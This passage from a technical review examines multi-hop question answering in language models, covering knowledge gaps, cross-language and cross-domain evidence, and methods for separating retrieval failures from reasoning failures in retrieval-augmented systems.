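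Most of the difficulty is therefore in the last hop, but this doesn't mean that the length of the chain causes it. In the *Candida* question, hop 4 requires subtracting 35 from 1968 and then going from a year to a party, the reverse of how texts usually state the fact. Hop 1 only requires knowing who wrote a play. The first two hops also look like an original MuSiQue question, so models may have seen them in training, whereas Claude wrote the later hops for this dataset. A test of position would have to place the same sub-question early in some chains and late in others.

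### The knowledge floor

Gu, Tong and colleagues then grouped the questions by how many of their single hops a model missed. When it missed none, it answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, and writing out its reasoning added 21.9 points. The gain shrank with every missed hop, reaching −0.7 points when the model missed three. They call this a knowledge floor, meaning that written reasoning helps a model combine facts but does not replace the ones it lacks. The pattern fits the formula for the value of a hint, in which a better chance of using a fact adds no value if the fact is unavailable.

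Multiple choice makes it less accurate to group questions by missed hops, because a model can get a hop right by guessing. Suppose a model guesses at random whenever it lacks the last fact. If it scores 66% on that hop, it has the fact for about 55% of questions and guesses right on another 11%, so one in six of its correct answers is a guess. The group with no missed hops therefore includes some questions for which the model lacks a fact. If the model guesses again on those, its success rate on the questions for which it has the facts is nearer 67% than 60%. The full question also has the same four options as its last hop, so a model with a vague preference for Fine Gael gets both right when that is the answer.

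Few questions fall in the group with three missed hops. If GPT-5.4's errors were independent, it would miss exactly three hops on about 19 of the 967 questions. Averaging over many models makes the result less noisy, but the same obscure or badly written questions probably recur in that group across models. Weaker models also contribute more to the group, and some of them gain less from reasoning on any question.

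The grouping only sorts questions, so it cannot show that the missing facts cause the loss. Written reasoning also raised accuracy on single hops, from 66.1% to 79.6% for GPT-5.4 on the last hop, so a model can sometimes answer a hop that it misses at first. A direct test would take questions whose facts a model lacks and add those facts to the prompt one at a time. If written reasoning began to help again after the prompt stated that Fine Gael was founded in 1933, the missing fact would be the cause.

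### The same facts in another language

Translation gives a cleaner control because it can change the link between two facts without changing the facts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and discarded any that their models could answer with a needed passage missing. GPT-4o mini translated the remaining 1,312 from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. An English passage can identify her as Shirley Temple while a French one says that she was chief of protocol.

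The table gives the F1 scores of Gemma 3 27B on two-hop questions, for English questions and averaged over all five question languages.

| Passages in a different language from the question | English questions | All five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.1 | 44.9 |
| Bridge passage | 55.5 | 45.2 |
| Answer passage | 48.6 | 42.1 |
| Both | 48.2 | 43.0 |

Across the four models in the study, changing the language of the bridge passage lowered F1 by an average of 0.8 points, while changing the language of the answer passage lowered it by 8.5. The drop for the answer passage ranged from 2.8 points for Gemma to 13.4 for Aya Expanse 8B. The small drop for the bridge passage suggests that linking facts across languages is not hard for these models, because changing that passage's language also requires a model to recognize Shirley Temple's name in one language and find it in another.

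The answer passage may matter more because the model must reply in the language of the question. An answer copied from a French passage scores little or no F1 on an English question, even if the model found the right fact. Meng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 answers and found mostly factual errors and imprecise answers, which they interpret as failures of reasoning. However, replies in the wrong language became more common for Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions when the passages were in other languages.

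Tests on the separate sub-questions also suggest that joining facts is not the main problem. Among the English questions Gemma got wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly 14% of the time when the passages were in English and 11% when at least one was not. The share fell from 18% to 8% for Chinese questions and rose only for Russian ones. These are shares of wrong answers, so they are not comparable with the compositionality gap. With Chinese questions and foreign passages, Gemma had missed the first sub-question in a third of the questions it got right.

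*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) randomly assigns one of 24 languages to each question and, separately, to each passage. The two gold passages are in different languages for 95.6% of the 7,405 test questions. The models received only the sentences that supported the answer. F1 was 10 to 16 points lower when the question and the two gold passages were in three different languages than when one gold passage matched the question's language.

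For GPT-4o mini, that fall was from 57.8 to 47.5. When both passages were in the same language but the question was in another, it scored 47.3. The loss therefore came from the difference in language between the question and the evidence, and having the two facts in different languages added nothing to it. Scores were 12 to 24 points lower when the passages were in different scripts than when they were in the same script, so unfamiliar spellings of names may matter more than language itself.

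XHotpotQA compares different questions with one another. It has no monolingual baseline because random assignment left no question with all its passages in one language. GPT-4o mini also did the translation. XHotpotQA's result on whether the bridge or the answer passage matters more is in the same direction as that of Meng and colleagues, but it is reliable for only one of three models.

Tests in which models answer from memory give similar results. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) wrote two-hop questions from Wikidata in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept the questions whose single hops a model answered correctly in that language and whose shortcut versions it got wrong in all five languages. Llama 3.1 70B missed 65% of these two-hop questions in English and Korean, 67% in Japanese and Spanish, and 70% in Chinese. This share,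 called the compositionality gap, varied more for Qwen2.5 72B, from 59% in English to 75% in Spanish.

For each language tested, Llama answered 420 to 582 questions correctly in English but not in that language. Kim and colleagues corrected 37% to 52% of these failures by doubling the output of 70 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Doubling the same number of randomly chosen heads corrected about 10%. For Qwen, the range was 12% to 35%, against about 5% for random heads. They added no facts, so at least some of the failures came from how the model used facts it already had. But the heads were chosen for their role in two-hop answers, and doubling them can also make correct answers wrong.

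### One subject at a time

To tell whether a drop in scores comes from crossing subjects, one needs to know how hard each subject is alone. In *PRISMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 multi-hop questions in each of five subjects to test a search system. A typical question asks which Japanese city is home to the company that created Super Mario Bros. The table gives DeepSeek-V3.2's exact-match scores when it answers from memory and when it uses the best of three methods that search Wikipedia in several steps.

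| Subject | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 51.3 | 76.0 |
| Music | 51.3 | 75.3 |
| Food | 43.3 | 62.0 |
| Games | 40.0 | 70.7 |
| Geography | 32.7 | 78.7 |

Geography went from the worst subject to the best once the model could look things up, which suggests that missing or unrecalled facts explained much of its low score. A question that links chemistry to geography could therefore look harder than a pure chemistry question even if linking the two subjects added no difficulty. However, the sets have no cross-subject counterparts, and some questions are imprecise. For example, the expected answer to a question about which country's capital the longest river in Africa flows through is Egypt, but the Nile also flows through Khartoum, the capital of Sudan.

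*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of subjects from one to four in closed-book conversations about science. Counting only tasks with definite answers, six large models succeeded in 38.7% of the conversations on one subject, 28.1% on two, 26.7% on three and 27.1% on four. Nearly all of the drop came with the second subject. Nobody checked whether the models knew each fact, so they may have done worse on several subjects because they lacked more of the facts. Gong and colleagues also combined only subjects that a text-similarity measure placed close together, so their results provide little evidence about distant ones.

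*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured the distance between the pages that held the evidence for a question. Accuracy fell with distance when the pages were in the same document (r = −0.26) but hardly changed with distance when they were in different documents (r = −0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy in the first case and 1% in the second. Models were more accurate on questions that spanned documents (75.7%) than on questions within one document (61.2%), possibly because many of the cross-document questions were simple comparisons. The models had documents to work from, so these results do not measure how well they recall facts.

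### A design that would isolate the crossing

No published study seems to vary the distance between domains while holding a model's knowledge of each fact fixed. One way to do it would be to use bridges that belong to two subjects. Hedy Lamarr was a film star who also shared a patent for a radio system with the composer George Antheil. Two descriptions of her and two facts about her give four questions:

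| Description of Lamarr | Year of her first Hollywood film (1938) | Year the patent was granted (1942) |
|---|---|---|
| The actress who played Delilah in the 1949 film *Samson and Delilah* | Film to film | Film to engineering |
| The person who shared a radio patent with George Antheil | Engineering to film | Engineering to engineering |

Every fact appears once in a question that stays within a subject and once in a question that crosses. The cost of crossing is

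average accuracy on the two same-subject questions − average accuracy on the two crossing questions

If a model has difficulty recalling the patent date, both averages fall about equally. The design also balances how much practice a model has had using each fact as a second step, which strongly affected results in the experiments by Karmim and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The experimenter would first ask the model for each fact separately, several times and without answer options, and keep only the bridges for which it recalls all four facts correctly.

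The main danger is that a model can use a shortcut instead of linking the facts. Texts about the patent mention Antheil and 1942 together, so a model can answer the engineering question without identifying Lamarr. Same-subject questions will often have such shortcuts, which would make linking facts across domains look harder merely because cross-domain questions lack them. The experimenter would have to drop these cases or match the questions on how often their first item and answer appear in the same text. Rerunning the questions with invented names and the facts supplied in the prompt would show whether the wording alone made some of them harder.

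To detect a five-point difference when accuracy is near 50%, the test would need about 1,600 questions of each type, or 800 bridges like Lamarr that pass the checks. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible source of material, with about ten million question chains at each length from one to four hops, built from Wikidata5M, and a subset sorted by knowledge domain. Those chains come from random walks, so an experimenter would still have to search the underlying facts for people, places and companies with well-known facts in two subjects.

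## Telling retrieval failures from reasoning failures when documents are supplied

To answer the *Jaws* question, a search system has to fetch one passage that names Steven Spielberg as the director and another that gives his birth year. If it replies "1975", the year the film came out, the mistake could have happened at any of four points.

| What goes wrong | In the *Jaws* question | A test that isolates it |
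|---|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | No page about Spielberg is among the results | Add the missing passage and ask again |
| The passage arrives without the fact | The page about Spielberg omits his birth year | Check whether the fetched text answers each hop |
| The model overlooks the fact | The birth year is in the twelfth of 18 passages | Tell the model which passages to read |
| The model sees both facts but does not join them | The model reads both passages and still answers 1975 | Supply the gold passages alone and see which errors remain |

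Retrieval and reasoning failures can be hard to tell apart when one search depends on the last. The system needs Spielberg's name to write its second query. If it misreads the first passage and takes the producer, Richard Zanuck, for the director, it will fetch Zanuck's page. A check of the fetched passages will then count this as a retrieval failure, although it began as a reading mistake.

### Judging whether a context is sufficient

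Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. To apply this definition at scale, they first labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, without looking at the reference answers or any model's response. They then compared automatic raters with those labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels, making about eight mistakes.

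The instructions require the rater to list the smaller questions the answer depends on, answer each from the text, and then give a verdict. In the worked example, the question is in which year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so the context is sufficient. Simply checking whether the reference answer appears in the text matched the human labels 81% of the time, but it requires already having the answer.

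The table gives results on the hand-labelled questions, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The models date from 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current systems.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
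| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers with sufficient context and eight without, while Claude gave two with and nineteen without. Better search could therefore have prevented at most half of GPT-4o's wrong answers but nearly all of Claude's.

A model can answer wrongly even when its context is sufficient. It may have overlooked a fact, failed to combine two facts, or copied an error from the text, since a sufficient context need not be accurate.

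The rater judged 55.4% of a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions to have insufficient context, although Trivedi and colleagues built the dataset so that the supplied paragraphs contain every fact needed to answer. On the questions it judged insufficient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 40% correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50% and GPT-4o 61%.

Some of these answers come from memory. One question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model has to recall the role. Other answers come from guesses, ambiguous questions or rater mistakes. The scores alone can't show whether MuSiQue's passages leave facts out or the rater was too strict about chains.

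### A check of every hop in MuSiQue

Checking the evidence at each hop helps separate retrieval failures from reasoning failures. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 2,417 MuSiQue questions. The model wrote one sub-question at a time, and a keyword search fetched three passages for each. At every hop, GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether all the passages fetched so far answered the sub-question, without seeing the expected answer. For example, a passage that names Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park* does not answer a sub-question about where he was born.

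Over all 6,404 hops, the judge found the needed fact 49.1% of the time. The share fell steeply along the chain:

| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact present | 68.5% | 43.7% | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Hops checked | 2,417 | 2,417 | 1,165 | 405 |

Later hops are harder to search for because the system must first identify the bridges that are their subjects. Some of the fall also comes from the mix of questions, since only the longer ones have a third or fourth hop.

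Mo and colleagues then compared the judge's verdicts with MuSiQue's record of which passage supports each hop. They excluded three hops that had no such record.

| Outcome | Hops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 | 30.7% |
| Gold passage present, fact missing | 1,749 | 27.3% |
| Gold passage and fact both present | 2,690 | 42.0% |

Document recall, the usual measure of a search program, cannot detect the cases in the middle row. It is the number of gold passages fetched divided by the number needed, so a passage counts if it is in the results, whatever its text says. If every gold passage is fetched but the page on Spielberg omits his birth year, recall is 100% even though the documents don't contain the answer to the *Jaws* question. Searching the text for the answer's wording is also unreliable, because "1946" could be the date of something else. That check passed 59.8%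 of hops, about 11 percentage points more than the judge did.

Recall and fact presence were almost uncorrelated among hops where the system answered wrongly (0.04, compared with 0.45 over all hops). However, this group contains 5,283 of the 6,404 hops, which is hard to reconcile with a system that answered about half of the questions correctly.

The 27.3% is probably much too high, because it counts a gold passage as present under a loose rule based on passages accumulated over the question. When Mo and colleagues matched each passage to its own hop, 3,275 hops had the gold passage, and the judge found the fact in 2,677 of them. The other 598 hops, about 9% of the total, had the passage but not the fact. They are 18% of the hops that lacked the fact, whereas the paper emphasizes the 47% that the loose rule gives.

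The loose rule counts 1,164 more hops as having the gold passage. The judge found the fact in only 13 of these, compared with 82% of the others. Such a large gap would be surprising if the judge had read those passages. The simplest explanation is that the system fetched many of them later in the question, after the judge had assessed the hop that needed them.

Even 9% may be an overestimate, because the judge makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 hops, it disagreed with human annotators on 16, and in 12 of those the humans found a fact it had missed. The sample had 100 hops of each verdict, so if those were the judge's verdicts, about 12% of the hops it marked as lacking the fact contained it. Such mistakes are most likely where the gold passage is present, so they could account for many of the 598. GPT-4.1-mini both answered the questions and judged the hops, so facts it tends to overlook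 can be counted as missing from the text.

Mo and colleagues offer two reasons to think that the passages really lack the facts. First, a different search program, which matches meaning instead of keywords, reproduced 77% of the failures on hops where both programs fetched the gold passage. Second, in 97.7% of cases, a search through every passage containing the answer's text found none that stated the needed fact. The repeated failures are weak evidence, though, because a judge that misreads a passage once will probably misread it again.

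A second search is another way to test the distinction. When the gold passage was missing, rewording the sub-question and fetching three more passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points. Fetching 20 candidates and keeping a stronger ranking model's top three raised it by 25.3 points. When the gold passage was present but lacked the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5 points. A second search therefore helps only when the passage is missing. It also wouldn't help if the fact were in the passage but overlooked, so this experiment can't distinguish an absent fact from an overlooked one.

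On three-hop questions, searching again at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while searching again only where a small trained classifier predicted a missing fact raised it by 2.1 points.

The audit makes the rater's verdict on MuSiQue less surprising. If a gold passage answers its sub-question 82% of the time and a question has about 2.65 hops, then all the facts are present for only about 0.82^2.65, or 59%, of questions. The other 41% would count as insufficient, which is not far from the 55.4% that Joren and colleagues found. However, both numbers depend on AI judges, and they could also be close because both judges are strict.

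Missing facts do not explain all the errors in the audit. The system still answered 31% of questions incorrectly when the classifier predicted no missing fact at any hop. The classifier matched the judge only 79% of the time, so some of these errors did involve a missing fact. In the rest, the model must have overlooked a fact or failed to use it.

### Pointing the model to the right passages

A direct way to test whether a model overlooked facts is to tell it where they are. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models 18 documents, two of which were gold (they contained the needed facts), and sometimes added the instruction "The answer is in Document X and Document Y." If accuracy rises when the instruction names the gold documents, the model had been overlooking them. Because the researchers placed the documents themselves, they could identify these failures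 by comparing accuracy with and without the instruction, and didn't need an AI judge.

They tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions and 402 questions from NeoQA, Glockner and colleagues' benchmark of invented news. On MuSiQue, the correct instruction improved every model's score by 1.7 to 12.2 points, wherever the gold documents were placed. It helped less on NeoQA, which has answer options.

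The gain is an upper limit on overlooking, as Zhang, Meng and Collier point out. An instruction that narrows 18 documents to two also makes the facts easier to join. They therefore ran a control with only the two gold documents. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, the scores were roughly as follows:

| What the model gets | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18 documents | 23% |
| 18 documents and the correct instruction | 34% |
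| The two gold documents only | 40% |

The instruction recovers about 11 of the 17 points lost when the other documents are included, which supports the conclusion that models lose accuracy in long prompts mainly by overlooking evidence. But this result reveals little about why Llama misses 60% of questions even without the other documents. Some of those answers are right but phrased differently from the reference, since looser scoring would raise MuSiQue scores by 8 to 15 points. The rest must include failures to combine facts, and perhaps questions whose gold passages lack the needed fact. Overlooked evidence therefore accounts for a minority of Llama's errors overall.

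A further control removed all the documents, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Zhang, Meng and Collier take this as proof that the models did not answer from memory. But the prompt told the models to use only the documents and to report when the documents did not contain the answer, so a model that could have answered from memory would still have declined.

The position of the gold documents mattered more than the distance between them. Ministral 8B answered 29.7% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when both were among the first six documents and 18.7% when both were among the middle six. With one in each group, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. This is the "weakest link effect", in which the less visible document limits the result.

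Much of this follows from the need to notice both documents. Let v be the chance of noticing a document in the first group and w the chance in the middle group. If the model notices each document independently and joins facts equally well wherever they appear, accuracy is proportional to v² when both documents are in the first group, w² when both are in the middle, and vw when they are split. The split score should then be the square root of 29.7 × 18.7, or 23.6%. The actual score is somewhat lower, at 21.5%, so the less visible document hurts accuracy more than this calculation predicts, though less than the name "weakest link" implies.

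Naming one of the two gold documents also helps. Qwen2.5 32B scored 30.5% on 600 MuSiQue questions when one gold document was in the first group and the other was in the middle. Naming one gold document and one wrong one raised the score to 35.8%, and naming both gold documents raised it to 46.7%. Naming two wrong documents lowered it to 14.0%, so the model followed the instruction even when it was misleading.

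Zhang, Meng and Collier compared Qwen3 8B with thinking on and off, and found it harder to mislead with thinking on. In that mode, it did about as well on NeoQA with 18 documents as with the two gold ones, and misleading instructions had little effect. They conclude that models that think before answering can find and combine the evidence despite the noise, and suggest that distractors may even prompt more careful checking.

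The results on MuSiQue were less favourable. Distractors still lowered the thinking model's accuracy, and the correct instruction raised its score by 2.6 to 5.4 points, compared with 3.0 to 8.6 points with thinking off. Thinking therefore reduced overlooking but did not eliminate it. On NeoQA, it also used about six times as many output tokens. These results come from one small model, so they are only weak evidence about the much larger thinking models in use now.

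### Counting facts that were found or already known

The researchers chose the documents in these experiments, but an agent that searches for itself may skip a page because it can already recall the page's contents. A check of the fetched passages would wrongly count this as a retrieval failure. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, count a fact as available if the agent visited the page containing it or can supply it from memory.

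The WebDetective benchmark has 200 questions that do not reveal the chain of facts leading to the answer. One asks who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. Its reference path goes from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes. An agent searches an edited copy of Wikipedia that hides each name until the agent has visited the page before it on the path. This blocks most shortcuts. After the search, the researchers ask the model about each missing fact separately, for example by having it complete "Kane Cornes has brother".

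The facts also count as available if a language model acting as judge can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. This rule avoids penalizing an agent for taking another sensible route to the answer, but it makes the category depend on how well the judge reads the pages and on the judge not answering from memory.

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing up to 40 searches or page visits per question. GPT-5 had every necessary fact for 79% of questions, the highest share of any model. They reported search failure rates of 21% to 46% even among top models. Grok 4 scored highest, at 56%, on their measure of how well models used available facts.

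That 56% is an F1 score, not the share of questions on which the model used its facts correctly. If s questions have every fact available, the model attempts a questions, and r answers are right with every fact available, then

F1 = 2r / (s + a)

GPT-5's published scores fit the following counts, with a = 197:

| GPT-5, 200 questions | Right | Wrong or declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact found or known | 88 | 70 | 158 |
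| At least one fact unavailable | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Total | 101 | 99 | 200 |

GPT-5 correctly answered 88 of the 158 questions for which it had every fact, or 55.7%, but its F1 was 176/355, or 49.6%. F1 was lower because GPT-5 also attempted 40 of the 42 questions for which it lacked a fact. Had it declined those 40, its F1 would have risen to about 56% without any improvement in how it used the facts. F1 therefore depends on both how well a model uses the facts and how often it guesses when one is missing.

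The table also shows that in 70 of GPT-5's 99 failures, every fact was available by this definition, so most of its failures were not search failures. But the definition is broad. An agent may visit a page and overlook the relevant sentence, or recall a fact when asked about it directly but not in the middle of a long search, as happens with closed-book questions. The agent also has to work out that Chad's stepmother matters, because the question doesn't state the chain. The 70 failures therefore include overlooked facts, recall failures and chains that the agent never thought of, as well as failures to join facts.

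To try to divide these failures further, the researchers gave each model only the useful evidence it had found, without the rest of its search history, and asked the question again. If it still failed, they concluded that it had forgotten what it knew, because it could not fill in the remaining facts from memory. If it now succeeded, they concluded that its search history had misled it. For GPT-5, the rates were 17.7% for forgetting and 32.9% for being misled.

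Under the published definitions, the two rates should sum to 100% of the failures, but they appear to be shares of the 158 questions. Even then, they imply 80 failures while the other scores imply 70, so they are best read as rough estimates. On average across models, forgetting was about 10 points more common than being led astray, but the reverse was true for GPT-5 and some other strong models. For those models, a cleaner record of what the search found might help more than further searching.

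### How searching in steps can beat gold context

Experimenters often treat the score with gold context as the best a search system could achieve, since a perfect search would fetch exactly those passages. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that systems can exceed it. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of fetching documents for a model before it answers. They tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops, in three conditions:

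- With no context, the models averaged 37.2%.
- With gold context, meaning the passages from which the question's author had built it, they averaged 69.1%.
- With iterative retrieval, in which the model searched up to five times, they averaged 80.9%.

In iterative retrieval, the first search uses the original question and returns ten passages. The model then writes a partial answer and either writes a new query or stops. Its input at each step contains the ten newest passages, up to two from each earlier step, and its own previous queries and partial answers. Every model scored higher with iterative retrieval than with gold context. GPT-4o gained the most, from 56.3% to 82.0%, and Mistral Large the least, from 72.6% to 75.3%.

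Most of that gain seems to come from letting the models reason. With gold context, GPT-4o wrote only ten tokens on average, so it had to combine the facts almost immediately. Astaraki and colleagues therefore reran three models with the same gold passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Gold context | Gold context, step by step | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
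| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction alone closed 78% to 85% of the gap between gold context and iterative retrieval. The remaining 3 to 4 points amount to 34 to 46 questions, a much smaller result than the paper's title suggests. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, though, and output length does not explain it for Claude with thinking off, which wrote more tokens with gold context (910) than with iterative retrieval (715).

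Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of iterative retrieval to evidence arriving in stages, which keeps the model's attention on a few useful passages. But a four-hop gold context was about 750 tokens long, while by the fifth step of iterative retrieval the model could be reading 18 passages of up to 220 words each, or nearly 4,000 words, so it is hard to see how the gold context could overload a model. Their analysis also found that the questions rescued by iterative retrieval were not concentrated among those with long gold contexts.

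Two other explanations fit the design better. The partial answers make the model write down each bridge before it looks for the next fact, which also helps models combine facts in closed-book tests. The search can also bring in useful passages that are not in the gold set. For example, a chemical compound often has several names, and a passage that gives the synonym used in the next document could connect two gold passages that otherwise seem unrelated. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but a test could do so by giving the model, all at once, every passage its own search had found and asking it to reason step by step.

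The advantage also depends on the search working well. On average, the search missed the evidence for at least one hop on only 16% of the chemistry questions. On questions a model could not answer from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the search covered every hop and 49.2% when it missed one. In SynthWorlds, where searches found only about half of the needed passages, models did far better with every document supplied than with repeated searches.

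Iterative retrieval can help a model answer questions it misses with gold context, but it can also distract the model on questions it would otherwise get right. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching in steps, but its overall score rose by 2.7 points, so it must have lost about 11% that it had answered correctly with gold context. The models also got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions that they had answered correctly with no documents.

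### Gold context as an upper bound

Researchers sometimes estimate how many points a system loses to poor search by subtracting its score from its score with gold context. For GPT-4o on the chemistry questions, this gives 56.3 − 82.0 = −25.7 points, because the system scored higher with search than with gold context. Allowing step-by-step reasoning in both conditions changes the figure to −3.9. The subtraction makes sense only if the model can reason in the same way in both conditions. Even then, the gold-context score is an upper limit only for the passages that the dataset's creators chose. Other passages can contain extra clues, and a passage labeled gold can lack the fact it is supposed to contain.

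Gold context is more useful when the same question is compared across conditions. If a model answers a question correctly with gold context but not with search, the search or the extra text caused the failure. If it answers correctly only with search, it had trouble using the gold passages as presented. If it fails with both, it may have trouble joining the facts, or the facts may be missing. An overall average hides these cases, as it did for Mistral Large.

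In the chemistry study, the share of errors attributed to reasoning depends heavily on the definition used. Astaraki and colleagues report that 87.3% of wrong answers were "composition failures", where the right answer or claim was somewhere in the retrieved text. The figure fell to 58.6% when they required the search to have covered every hop. Prompted language models assigned these labels by reading the search logs, and a hop counted as covered if any snippet mentioned its key entity or relation. A snippet that mentioned Spielberg without his birth year would pass, as it does under document recall, so some of the 58.6% may be due to missing facts. A stricter judge that checked whether the text answers each sub-question would move those errors out of the reasoning category, but it is unknown how many there are.
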